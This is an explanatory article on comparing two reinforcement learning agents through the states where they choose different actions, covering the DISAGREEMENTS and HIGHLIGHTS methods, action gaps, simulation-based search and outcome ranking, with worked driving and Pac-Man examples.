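# Comparing two reinforcement learning agents by the states where they disagree

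## What does it mean for two agents to disagree?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Two agents that learned the same task can behave quite differently, either because their designers gave them different goals or because of chance differences in training. One way to find the differences is to put both agents in the same simulated situations and keep those where they choose different next moves. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) turned this idea into a method for showing people how agents differ. An early version of the paper circulated in 2021, and later that year *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to agents that are equally competent but pursue different strategies.

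### States, actions and rewards

In the driving task that Gajcin and colleagues used, a self-driving car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road and has to merge into the right lane, where another car drives straight ahead at a steady speed. The *state* describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of ten numbers, five for each car: two coordinates, a heading, a speed and a steering angle. In every state the agent picks one of five *actions*: speed up by 10%, slow down by 10%, turn the wheel three degrees left, turn it three degrees right, or change nothing. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The agent gets 1,000 points for a successful merge, loses 1,000 for a crash and loses 10 for leaving the road, with smaller terms for such things as progress and distance from the other car.

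A car can merge well in two ways. A cautious car slows down and merges behind the other vehicle, while a fast car speeds up and merges in front.

The rule by which an agent picks an action in each state is its *policy*, written π. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, that is, one run from start to finish. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

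G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a crash fifty steps ahead weighs about 605 points in the present decision instead of 1,000.

Many agents choose actions using *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. Suppose that, at a gap in the traffic, the fast car's Q-values are 800 for speeding up, 650 for slowing down, and lower for every other action. A *greedy* agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the car speeds up. The *state value*, the return expected from the state, is then the highest Q-value, 800. The *action gap*, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values, is 150 and roughly measures how much the choice matters. These figures are estimates the agent learned from its own reward function. If the cautious car values the same state at 820, it is not necessarily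 better off, because the two cars' scales may differ.

### Why average scores are not enough

The usual way to compare two agents is to run each many times and average the returns. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives a hypothetical case in which this fails. One robot cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. Another cooks a decent breakfast every day. Their expected returns are equal, but most people would still have a firm preference between them.

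Driving scores have the same weakness. CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a car's score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, divided by one plus the sum of its penalties. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light, a penalty of 0.4, scores 100/1.4, or about 71. A car that finishes and stops at every red light, but drives slowly enough over one quarter of the route to get the full slow-driving penalty, also 0.4, scores about 71 too. The two cars get the same score for opposite faults, and the difference would matter to a passenger. CARLA revised an earlier version of the formula in March 2025 because entrants had learned to raise their scores by ending the run partway.

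Two agents with equal scores can behave differently even when neither is faulty. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used the same algorithm three times to train a simulated cheetah to run. All three policies performed well, but one started with a small hop, another started by walking, and the third went from a medium hop into a larger jump.

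When two agents score differently, their scores don't show where the gap comes from. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The best averaged 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. The weaker two had similar scores, but one had a restricted view of oncoming cars and the other had half the training. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, compared two agents on CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. One scored 500, the maximum, and the other 131. On 10,000 fresh states, half from each agent's own runs, they chose the same push 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give. The agents therefore differed in nearly half of the states, and the 369-point gap doesn't show which of those differences lowered the weaker agent's score.

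### The disagreement state

Amitai and Amir define a *disagreement state* as any state s in which two agents, with policies π₁ and π₂, choose different actions:

π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

The set of disagreement states is D = {s ∈ S : π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)}, where S is the set of all states. Both policies receive the same s, so heavier traffic or a worse starting position for one car cannot explain the difference. The definition depends only on actions. Two cars can put very different values on a state and still agree there because both brake. They can also disagree when their Q-values are almost identical, if the top two actions come out in opposite order. Amitai and Amir then use the values to rank the disagreements by importance.

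In a very small world with known rules, a program can list every disagreement. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use a technique called model checking to establish whether policies behave identically. Their tool starts at the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The resulting map contains all the behaviour relevant to a given objective, with the probability of each step. If the maps of two policies match, the policies behave identically with respect to that objective. The map omits states that the policy never reaches, which saves work and is sensible for most purposes.

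The merging task already has too many states to check one by one. If each of its ten numbers could take only 100 values, there would be 10²⁰ states, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need more than three thousand years. Coarser cells shorten the list but can make the agents look more alike than they are. Liu divided each of CartPole's four state variables into four bins, which gives 256 cells, and extracted rules of the form "in this cell, push left" from eight agents. Rules from different agents agreed at a mean rate of 0.999. Liu attributes that figure to the grid and does not take it as evidence of shared behaviour. The eight agents included the pair that agreed on only 51.4% of actual states.

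In a large world, then, the practical course is to sample. The researcher runs the agents in the simulator, usually with one of them driving and the other answering at each step, and records the disagreements that turn up. What comes out is an estimate of a rate,

P(π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)) for s drawn from μ,

where μ is the distribution of states in the sample. The choice of μ matters a good deal. A cautious car seldom enters the narrow gaps where a fast car spends much of its time, so a sample from the cautious car's drives will contain few disagreements about narrow gaps. Hussing and colleagues define μ as the average of the states that the policies themselves visit. The Atari experiments in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) took their states from recordings of expert play instead. A disagreement rate means little until one knows which states went into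 it.

### Random, continuous and redundant actions

The formula π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s) applies only when each agent has one definite action in each state. Some agents instead draw their action at random from a probability distribution π(a|s), and comparing single draws from these agents is misleading. For example, two copies of an agent that brakes half the time and accelerates half the time will choose different actions in half of all trials, even though their policies are identical.

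The remedy is to compare the distributions. A common measure, and the basis of the one Hussing and colleagues use, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a|s) log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)],

which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Suppose one car brakes with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and both otherwise accelerate. Their most likely action is the same, so a comparison of favourite actions finds nothing, but the divergence is about 0.23. Now take probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The favourite actions differ, yet the divergence is below 0.001 and nobody could see the difference on the road.

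*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler rule, which counts a difference in behaviour when the most likely actions differ, or when the most likely action is the same but its probability differs by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, this rule catches the first pair of cars, but it also flags the trivial second pair. Yao and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that policies in real life are often nearly deterministic, and for such policies it should do little harm.

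The agents' randomness also affects how different they look. Hussing and colleagues consider agents that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where a higher temperature α makes the choice more random. They prove that if the two agents' Q-values in a state differ by at most κα for every action, where κ is a positive constant, the divergence there is at most 2κ. The same difference in Q-values can therefore produce a large disagreement between two nearly greedy agents and a negligible one between two very random agents.

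When actions are continuous, two agents disagree in nearly every state if any difference counts. For example, two separately trained cars that can set their steering wheels to any angle will almost never choose exactly the same one. The definition should therefore count a state as a disagreement only when the distance between the two actions exceeds a threshold, ‖π₁(s) − π₂(s)‖ > ε. Hussing and colleagues add up the straight-line distance between actions over 100 steps, which gives an overall figure without a threshold. Picking out individual states does require one, and choosing its value takes judgement about the task, because half a degree of steering hardly matters in a car park but may matter a great deal at motorway speed.

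Even with a short list of discrete actions, different actions can have the same effect. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, call actions redundant when they lead from the same state to the same next state. One of their test worlds has several "right" actions that all do the same thing, so two agents that favoured different ones would disagree constantly while following the same path. Yao and colleagues guard against this by counting a state as a *diverging state* only if the agents' likely next states differ as well as their actions. But that condition covers only one step. Amitai and Amir mention two cars that overtake a slower vehicle on opposite sides and reach the same position moments later. Their next states differ, and only a longer simulation would show that the disagreement had no lasting effect.

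### Ability and preference

A disagreement can be interpreted in two main ways. Gajcin and colleagues call it *ability-based* if one agent has learned the task less well, and *preference-based* if both are competent but weigh the objectives differently. In their experiments, a car with a tenth of the normal training failed to learn any meaningful strategy, so its disagreements with a fully trained car come from lack of ability. The cautious car and the fast car disagree about whether to brake because their reward functions put different weights on progress. Gajcin and colleagues criticized existing methods, including the early version of Amitai and Amir's, for treating every difference as one of ability. This criticism fits the published version less well, because it includes highway agents with deliberately different driving habits, but it still does not sort disagreements by kind.

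A buyer needs the distinction because a gap in ability is a reason to reject the weaker agent, whereas a difference in preference is a matter of taste. Drivers already face choices of taste. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual lists speed profiles from "Sloth", which keeps under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. Someone who compared two cars without knowing their profiles and saw one brake early could easily mistake caution for incompetence, or incompetence for caution.

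A developer checking a new version of an agent against the old one needs to decide whether a change in behaviour is a fault to repair or a new strategy to approve. The number of disagreements can be overwhelming. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a handful of learning updates can change the greedy action in a large fraction of states. Many of these changes may reflect neither ability nor preference. When the action gap, the difference in estimated value between the top two actions, is small, a slight shift in the estimates is enough to reverse their order. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* points to small action gaps as one reason separately trained Atari agents agreed so little.

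In the merging task, the total number of disagreements is a poor measure of how much two agents differ. Gajcin and colleagues trained pairs of cars on the same reward function for the same number of steps, and the pairs still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times over 1,000 episodes. One car from the pair with 2,910 disagreements had only 1,490 with a baseline car whose reward function gave no weight to progress. Gajcin and colleagues therefore sort disagreements by how each agent values the state where they disagree and the state where it ends up.

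## Why can agents with different strategies act alike in important states?

The simplest way to compare two agents is to watch a short summary of each one's behavior. Amitai and Amir developed their method because such summaries can hide the differences between agents. Two competent agents often act the same way in the states that a summary picks out, and a two-line proof shows why.

### How HIGHLIGHTS summarises one agent

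A *strategy summary* is a small set of clips or states chosen to show a person how an agent behaves. Raw recordings are a poor substitute, because a self-driving car may spend an hour stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing only the states where the choice of action matters most. A motorway exit is one of their examples. A car that misses it faces a long detour, whereas a car that misses a turn in a city can often take the next one and arrive at about the same time. They measure the importance of a state by the spread of the agent's Q-values there:

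I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and computes I(s) at every step. It keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the least important when it finds a more important one. Each state comes with a clip of what happened just before and after. In the experiments, the agents played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, and 50 simulated games yielded five clips of 40 states each. Important states included those where a ghost was very close or where Pac-Man could eat one. Because all five clips can show nearly the same situation, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. With either version, people picked the better of two agents more often than with random clips.

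The minimum in the formula causes trouble when there are many actions. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, moved from a version of the game with four moves to one with nine joystick actions. Some of these overlap, since "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, and two of their three agents clearly neglected certain actions. An agent that has hardly tried an action may give it an arbitrarily low Q-value, and then the spread reflects an untested guess. Huber and colleagues therefore replaced the lowest Q-value with the second-highest:

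I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − second-highestₐ Q(s, a)

This is the action gap, and Amitai and Amir used it in the version of HIGHLIGHTS that they compared with their own method.

The two formulas can rate the same state very differently. Suppose a ghost is closing in and the Q-values are 300 for left, 295 for up and −500 for right. The original formula gives 800 and the later one gives 5. Both figures are defensible, because a wrong move would end the game but either escape will do. The later formula can rate a dangerous state too low, however. If the two best actions are really the same move under two names, as left and up-left often are, the gap is close to zero however dangerous the alternatives. The original formula can rate a state too high. When *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied it to a small Pac-Man game, it picked out states right beside the food, where turning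 away would lose a lot of reward but nobody would expect an agent to need guidance. Neither formula suits a car that can set its wheel to any angle, since, as *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) points out, the earlier summary methods all needed a discrete set of actions.

### Why the summaries look alike

Amitai and Amir argue that good agents tend to find the same states important, because reaching the goal or escaping a danger matters under almost any strategy. Good agents also tend to choose the best action in those states, so HIGHLIGHTS produces much the same clips for both, even if their policies differ across large parts of the world. In the merging task, both the cautious car and the fast car would brake if the other vehicle swerved towards them. Summaries full of near-collisions would show both cars braking and leave out the stretch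 of road where the cautious car hangs back and the fast car accelerates.

Amir and Amir had already suggested showing disagreements instead, as future work. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) also proposed that a summary meant for choosing between agents should emphasise the regions where their decisions differ.

That good agents agree on which moments matter is a generalisation about tasks. That they choose the same action there follows from simple arithmetic, provided their Q-values are close. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two agents' Q-values, measured on the same scale, and suppose that in state s they differ by at most ε for every action. Let a be the first agent's best action and b any other action. If the first agent's action gap exceeds 2ε, then Q₁(s, a) > Q₁(s, b) + 2ε, and therefore

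Q₂(s, a) ≥ Q₁(s, a) − ε > Q₁(s, b) + ε ≥ Q₂(s, b).

So the second agent also ranks a above every alternative, and both agents choose it.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses this argument to compare an agent's estimated Q-values with the optimal ones in tasks with two actions. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves the same result for any number of actions. The same arithmetic applies when another agent's Q-values replace the optimal ones.

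Here are two invented states from the merging task, with ε = 40. The table leaves out the two steering actions, which both cars rate far below the rest.

| State | Car | Speed up | No change | Slow down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped lorry ahead | Fast | −300 | −250 | 600 | Slow down |
| Stopped lorry ahead | Cautious | −340 | −285 | 630 | Slow down |
| Open lane | Fast | 510 | 490 | 440 | Speed up |
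| Open lane | Cautious | 480 | 520 | 470 | No change |

When the fast car is behind the lorry, its gap is 850 points, far above 2ε = 80, so differences of 40 points or less could not change the order. In the open lane, the gap is only 20 points, and differences of 30 points are enough to reverse the order. The two cars disagree there, but the fast car estimates that it would lose only 20 points by copying the cautious one.

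If the agents choose different actions a₁ and a₂, the second agent rates a₂ at least as highly as a₁, so the first agent can rate a₁ at most 2ε above a₂. By its own estimates, neither agent would lose more than 2ε by taking the other's action once and then returning to its own policy. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) describes a related trade-off, in which a larger gap between the values of two actions makes confusing them more harmful but less likely.

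Similar agents therefore disagree mostly in states where little is at stake. HIGHLIGHTS with the later formula selects the states with the largest gaps, where similar agents are bound to agree. The original formula gives a weaker guarantee. It gives the state in the ghost example a score of 800, yet a second agent whose values differ by only 3 points could prefer going up over going left.

### How many disagreements remain

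How often two agents disagree depends on how common small gaps are. Farahmand assumes that the share of states with a gap above zero but no larger than t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants that depend on the task. Two agents whose Q-values are everywhere within ε of each other can disagree only where the gap is at most 2ε. Leaving aside exact ties, their disagreement rate is at most c(2ε)^ζ.

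Suppose ζ = 1 and c = 0.001, so that at most t in every thousand states have a gap of t points or less. With ε = 40, the cars disagree in at most 8% of states and lose at most 80 points each time, so the average loss is at most 6.4 points per state. If ε halves, both limits halve and the limit on the average loss falls to 1.6 points. Performance can therefore improve much faster than the Q-value estimates. In Farahmand's demonstration, which used a chain of 500 states, the error in the Q-values shrank roughly as 0.95^k after k rounds of computation, while the loss in performance shrank roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At these rates, 100 rounds would cut the error to about 0.6% of its starting value and the loss to less than 0.01%.

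A version of the argument also covers continuous actions. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with a measure of how steeply the value falls as an action moves away from the best one. The steeper the fall, the closer an agent with imperfect estimates stays to the best action. By the same reasoning, two similar cars should steer most alike where a wrong angle would reduce the value most.

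Agents in training provide some evidence that many disagreements have little effect on scores. Successive versions of one agent are very similar, yet Schaul and colleagues found that a single learning update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states in a typical run on Atari games. Late in training, each update still changed it in about 5% of states, although performance had stopped changing. Scores could hardly have stayed level if many of those switches had done much harm. An algorithm that widens action gaps made the switches much rarer, as expected if many of them are between actions of nearly equal value.

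Small gaps only partly explain the switches, which also fell sharply when Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear model. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how each update on a small batch of states also changes the network's outputs for other states. The differences between two networks' Q-values therefore need attention as well as the gaps.

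Some tasks contain no large gaps. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) includes one in which the agent repeatedly chooses whether to switch a light or keep its current setting. A wrong switch takes at most three steps to undo, so no action is terrible. The learned values ranked the two actions wrongly in some states, and more training was unlikely to help. A HIGHLIGHTS summary of such a task would still show the five "most important" states, even though none of them would matter much.

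### Where the argument fails

Everything above depends on ε being small compared with the gaps, and agents trained on sharply different rewards break that condition. Huber and colleagues trained one Pac-Man agent on the normal score, under which successive ghosts are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, and rewarded another only for eating power pills, the large pellets that make ghosts edible. When an edible ghost is next to Pac-Man, the first agent gains a lot by chasing it and the second gains almost nothing, so they can easily disagree in a state that is among the most important for the first agent.

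Agents' reward functions often overlap, so agents with different strategies can still act alike in states that matter to all of them. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway. All three earned reward for avoiding collisions, so one would expect them to behave alike when a crash is close. Only one earned reward for driving in the rightmost lane, so the choice of lane could make a large difference to that agent's expected reward and hardly any to the others'.

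Even agents with the same rewards can value actions very differently if they plan to do different things next, because an action's Q-value depends on what the agent's own policy does afterwards. Braking may be a bad move for a car that is about to pull in front of another, but the right one for a car that plans to merge behind. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) distinguishes *critical states*, where a policy strongly prefers a few actions over all others, from *strategy-critical states*, where the preferred actions differ between strategies. Most of the strategy-critical states found in the study came just before the agents committed to a strategy. In such a state, each car may have a large gap in Q-values, but in favour of opposite actions. Both routes may still turn out well, so these gaps do not prove that the disagreement affects the final score.

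Two agents' Q-values can also be on different scales, so Amitai and Amir rescale each agent's values to run from 0 for its lowest to 1 for its highest. If one agent's original values run from −1,000 to 1,000 and another's from 0 to 200, a 20-point gap becomes 0.01 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second. Rescaling puts the values in the same range, but it doesn't ensure that a given difference has the same meaning for both agents.

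Impaired perception is more dangerous because it makes ε large in the states where mistakes do serious harm. In Frogger, for example, a car may be about to reach the lane in front of the frog. An agent that detects the car should give hopping forward a very low Q-value. Amitai and Amir's agent with the restricted view may receive almost the same input as it would from an empty road, and so rate hopping forward highly. The two agents then disagree about a move that could kill the frog.

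An agent can also be confidently wrong, estimating a large gap in favour of a bad action. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains how this happens. Ordinary noise in the estimates does harm mainly when the real gap is medium-sized. When the gap is very large, the noise doesn't change the order of the actions, and when it is very small, the wrong action is nearly as good. But learning also spreads errors from state to state, because an agent estimates an action's value partly from the value of the state it leads to. Suppose a car overrates the hard shoulder by 900 points, perhaps because it has seldom driven there. Turning onto it is really 300 points worse than staying in lane. With γ = 0.99, the error adds 891 points to the estimate for turning, so turning looks 591 points better. HIGHLIGHTS would rate this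 state as important, and a better-trained car would choose a different action in it.

An action gap computed from an agent's own Q-values is therefore only that agent's estimate of the stakes. Amir and Amir noted that a weak agent might fail to pick out the states that people would consider important. They suspected that this made the summaries of their two less-trained Pac-Man agents less useful, and suggested combining the importance scores of several agents. That would help if one agent overlooked a danger that the others detected, but not much if they had all learned the same error.

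### When the summaries show different states

Summaries made separately for each agent can also have too little in common to compare. If one shows a car in heavy traffic and the other shows a car on an empty road, a viewer cannot tell whether the cars drive differently or met different conditions. Amitai and Amir point out that such summaries never show how the other agent would have acted in the same situation.

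In the paper's highway experiment, for example, one agent earned reward for keeping its distance from other vehicles, and another for driving fast in the rightmost lane. By coincidence, every clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the distance-keeping agent showed it in the rightmost lane. A viewer could easily have concluded that this was the agent that preferred that lane.

Longer summaries would make such coincidences rarer, but even a very long recording of the cautious car's drives may not include a narrow gap like the one the fast car faced. To compare how the two cars handle that gap, someone has to put the cautious car in the fast car's position and record what it chooses.

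### Summaries in words

Work on single-agent summaries has since moved from showing behaviour towards explaining it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined selected clips with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into parts from different kinds of reward. This could show whether a car braked mainly to avoid a crash or to keep its distance.

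*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in text instead of showing clips. Its system, SySLLM, turns each observation and action into text, such as a record that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. A large language model then reads these records and describes the agent's goals and habits. For long recordings, it summarises the parts separately and then summarises the summaries. The model writes several versions, and a program selects one that is neither the closest to the average nor the furthest from it, to balance general patterns with specific detail.

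To check the results, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students who had worked with such agents to watch two-minute videos and write their own summaries. With partial matches counted as half, the generated texts covered 84% of these experts' points on average, and 84% of the points in the generated texts matched something an expert had written. Some of the unmatched points were made up. One text said an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles, which every expert rejected. In a separate study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the texts to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but the texts did not make them significantly better at matching a summary to the right agent, so the preference is weak evidence that they understood the agents better.

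One advantage of written summaries for comparing agents is that they can include habits that involve little risk. SySLLM can pick these up because it looks for patterns across whole episodes and does not select states by their action gaps. In a task that required finding a key and unlocking a door, it described an agent with a narrow field of view as following the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. HIGHLIGHTS could easily miss such a routine.

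However, each text still describes only one agent. The published extract about a second agent, which had a wider view, describes how it turns towards the nearest key or door but does not mention walls, so a reader of both extracts learns one agent's habit but not whether the other shares it. Admoni and colleagues leave summaries that contrast policies to future work.

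## How does simulation find and rank disagreements?

To find out how the cautious car would handle a gap that only the fast car reaches, a program can let the fast car drive there and then switch control to the cautious car. Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, does this wherever the two agents choose different actions. It then ranks the results and turns the top few into video clips. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 29 works that summarise an agent's policy, but only DISAGREEMENTS and the method that Gajcin and colleagues built on it compare one policy with another.

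### One episode, step by step

One agent, the *Leader*, controls the simulation. At every step, the program also checks which action the other agent, the *Disagreer*, would choose in the same state. As long as the two actions match, the Leader continues.

Suppose the fast car leads the simulation and draws level with the other vehicle after 40 steps. The fast car's highest Q-value is for speeding up, whereas the cautious car's is for slowing down. The program records the state as a disagreement and lets the cautious car drive for a fixed number of steps, h. With h = 10, the cautious car drops back behind the other vehicle, and the program stores the ten states it passes through. The program then returns the simulator to step 40, where the fast car speeds up, as it would have done anyway, and the search resumes at step 41.

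The fast car's own next ten states provide the other half of the comparison. These two ten-step runs are the *disagreement trajectories*, and the last state of each, at step 50, is its *outcome*. In pseudocode, the search looks like this:

```
FIND(Leader, Disagreer, episodes, h)
  pairs ← empty list
  repeat for each episode:
    start the simulator
    trace ← [first state]
    branches ← empty list
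    while the episode has not ended:
      s ← current state
      a ← Leader's best action in s
      b ← Disagreer's best action in s
      if a ≠ b:
        snapshot ← copy of the whole simulator
        run ← empty list
        repeat h times, or until the episode ends:
          take the Disagreer's best action
          add the new state to run
        restore the simulator from snapshot
        add (position of s in trace, run) to branches
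      take action a
      add the new state to trace
    for each (position, run) in branches:
      leaderRun ← the next h states of trace after position
      add (position, trace, leaderRun, run) to pairs
  return pairs
```

The amount of extra simulation depends on how often the agents disagree. In a 100-step episode with 30 disagreements and h = 10, the Leader acts for 100 steps and the Disagreer for up to 300.

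Gajcin and colleagues use nearly the same procedure, but run both policies separately from the disagreement state before returning control to the Leader. In a simulator without chance events, the two versions produce the same pair of runs, because the Leader would repeat the same steps when it regains control.

Branching short runs off a longer one is an older technique, which *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used to train agents. Its "vine" procedure simulates the longer run, picks some of the states along it, and tries several actions from each, with a short run after every action. *Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) describes a follow-up to DISAGREEMENTS that also needs only one agent. It shows what the agent did beside what would have happened after a different action, such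 as its second choice.

In both of these methods, the branches from a state begin with different actions but then follow the same policy. In DISAGREEMENTS, the branches follow different policies throughout, so with h = 10 the two cars may differ in up to ten decisions. The distance between their outcomes therefore can't be attributed to the first decision alone, and measuring that decision's share requires a separate calculation.

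### Why the agents swap roles

The search finds disagreements only in states that the Leader reaches, so it covers few narrow gaps when the Leader is cautious. Amitai and Amir therefore repeat the procedure with the roles reversed, which produces a set of disagreements and a summary for each Leader. The choice of Leader is also informative because where an agent drives reflects its preferences.

Swapping roles still misses some situations. If the fast car cuts in front of the other vehicle and the cautious car then takes over, the cautious car may face a state that it would never have reached alone. DISAGREEMENTS creates such states in its branches but does not check them for new disagreements. Yao and colleagues check them with a program that splits the run in two at each state where the policies diverge, follows a different policy in each new run, and splits again whenever the policies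 next diverge. The number of runs can double with each round of splits, so ten rounds could produce 1,024 runs from one starting point. Yao and colleagues keep this manageable by limiting the number of rounds, and they found that a small limit often covered enough diverging states for their purposes.

Following every branch also changes the mix of states in the sample. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a related procedure for collecting training data. It draws several actions from an expert at randomly chosen states but continues the episode along only one path, because continuing along all of them would over-represent states late in the episode. Similarly, if two cars disagree mostly after the merge, following every branch will give a higher disagreement rate than following a single Leader.

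### Errors in the printed listing

The pseudocode in Amitai and Amir's papers does not always match their description of the method. The most serious error is in the 2021 version, where each step of the branch looks up the Disagreer's action for the original disagreement state and stores that same state again. A literal implementation would end up with h copies of that state and no outcome to rank. The 2022 version corrects both lines.

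The 2022 listing still has several smaller errors that a programmer would notice at once. It creates a list called D but later reads from one called Ds, and it stores the Leader's states in a list whose name doesn't match the one created at the start. It also increments a counter that it never initializes or uses.

A less obvious problem is that the loops over episodes and branch steps share the counter i. This is harmless in Python, where each loop tracks its own position. In a literal C translation with the Frogger settings (ten episodes and five branch steps), every branch would leave the counter at 6. If every episode contained a disagreement, the program would never finish. With the Highway settings of ten and ten, it would stop after the first episode that contained a disagreement.

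The printed listing also omits the first state of each episode from the Leader's trace, never checks whether the Disagreer's run has ended early, and shows only one assignment of roles. The pseudocode above fixes the first two problems, and calling it a second time with the agents swapped fixes the third. The pseudocode also explicitly saves a copy of the simulator, whereas the printed listing reloads the simulation from the list of disagreement states, which works only if each entry contains everything the simulator needs.

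### Settings and clips

Amitai and Amir used these settings for the Frogger game and the simulated highway:

| Setting | Frogger | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated episodes | 10 | 10 |
| Steps after the disagreement (h) | 5 | 10 |
| Clips in a summary | 5 | 5 |
| States in a clip | 10 | 20 |
| Most states that two clips may share | 3 | 5 |

A Frogger clip shows four states before the disagreement, the disagreement itself and five states after it. Both agents are on screen at once, marked by rectangles of different colours, and they move together until they disagree. In one of Amitai's Highway examples, both cars start in the same position, then one stays in the top lane and the other moves to the bottom lane. Amitai and Amir write in the 2021 version that they slowed the videos down because two agents are harder to follow than one.

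The five highest-ranked disagreements might all come from the same few seconds. If two cars disagree at steps 40, 41 and 42, the three clips will look almost identical. Amitai and Amir therefore apply three rules to the summary:

- No two trajectories may begin in the same state or end in the same state.
- A pair of runs is excluded if the Leader and the Disagreer are in the same state one step before the end.
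- Two trajectories may share no more than the number of states in the table.

The second rule removes many cases where the agents separate briefly and then come back together. The third effectively sets a minimum distance between disagreements in the same episode. If the frog doesn't return to an earlier state, two ten-state Frogger clips that start d steps apart share 10 − d states, so the disagreements must be at least seven steps apart. In Highway, the minimum is 15 steps.

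The paper does not explain how the program searches for the best set of clips. The simplest way is to go down the ranked list, skip any disagreement that breaks a rule, and stop after choosing five.

These rules compare states for exact equality, which limits their use when states contain continuous numbers. In the merging task, two episodes could produce almost the same near-miss, with the cars a few centimetres further apart in one, and both clips would pass these checks. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the single-agent method that replaces the most similar clip, would be better at catching such near-duplicates. Amitai and Amir list greater diversity between clips as future work.

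### Ranking by outcome

To rank the disagreements, Amitai and Amir compare the two outcomes. The program first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, a step called *min-max normalisation*:

Q′(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The minimum and maximum cover all of that agent's states and actions. An agent's value for a state is then its highest normalised Q-value there, and the total value of a state is the sum for both agents:

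V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s), where V_L(s) = maxₐ Q′_L(s, a) and V_D(s) = maxₐ Q′_D(s, a)

If s_L is the Leader's outcome and s_D is the Disagreer's, the *last-state importance* of the disagreement is

Im = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Suppose that the fast car's Q-values run from −1,000 to 1,000 and the cautious car's from −500 to 500. The fast car leads and merges in front of the other vehicle, while the cautious car, in its branch, gets stuck behind it and misses the merge. The numbers are invented:

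| Outcome | Fast car's value | Cautious car's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's (merged in front) | 800, normalised to 0.9 | 300, normalised to 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Disagreer's (stuck behind) | −400, normalised to 0.3 | −300, normalised to 0.2 | 0.5 |

The importance is |1.7 − 0.5| = 1.2, out of a possible 2. The score is high because both agents value the first outcome much more than the second. The absolute value removes the sign, so the score doesn't show whose outcome was better, though a program could easily store the sign too. If the agents value the outcomes in opposite ways, their differences cancel out, which is a serious weakness.

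Because the formula subtracts one state value from another, each agent's minimum Q-value drops out. If Δ_L and Δ_D are the differences between the two outcomes on the agents' original scales, and R_L and R_D are the ranges of their Q-values, then

Im = |Δ_L / R_L + Δ_D / R_D|

In the example, this is 1,200/2,000 + 600/1,000 = 1.2. Normalisation therefore affects the ranking only by setting how much weight each agent's values get. An agent with a wider range of values gets less weight per point.

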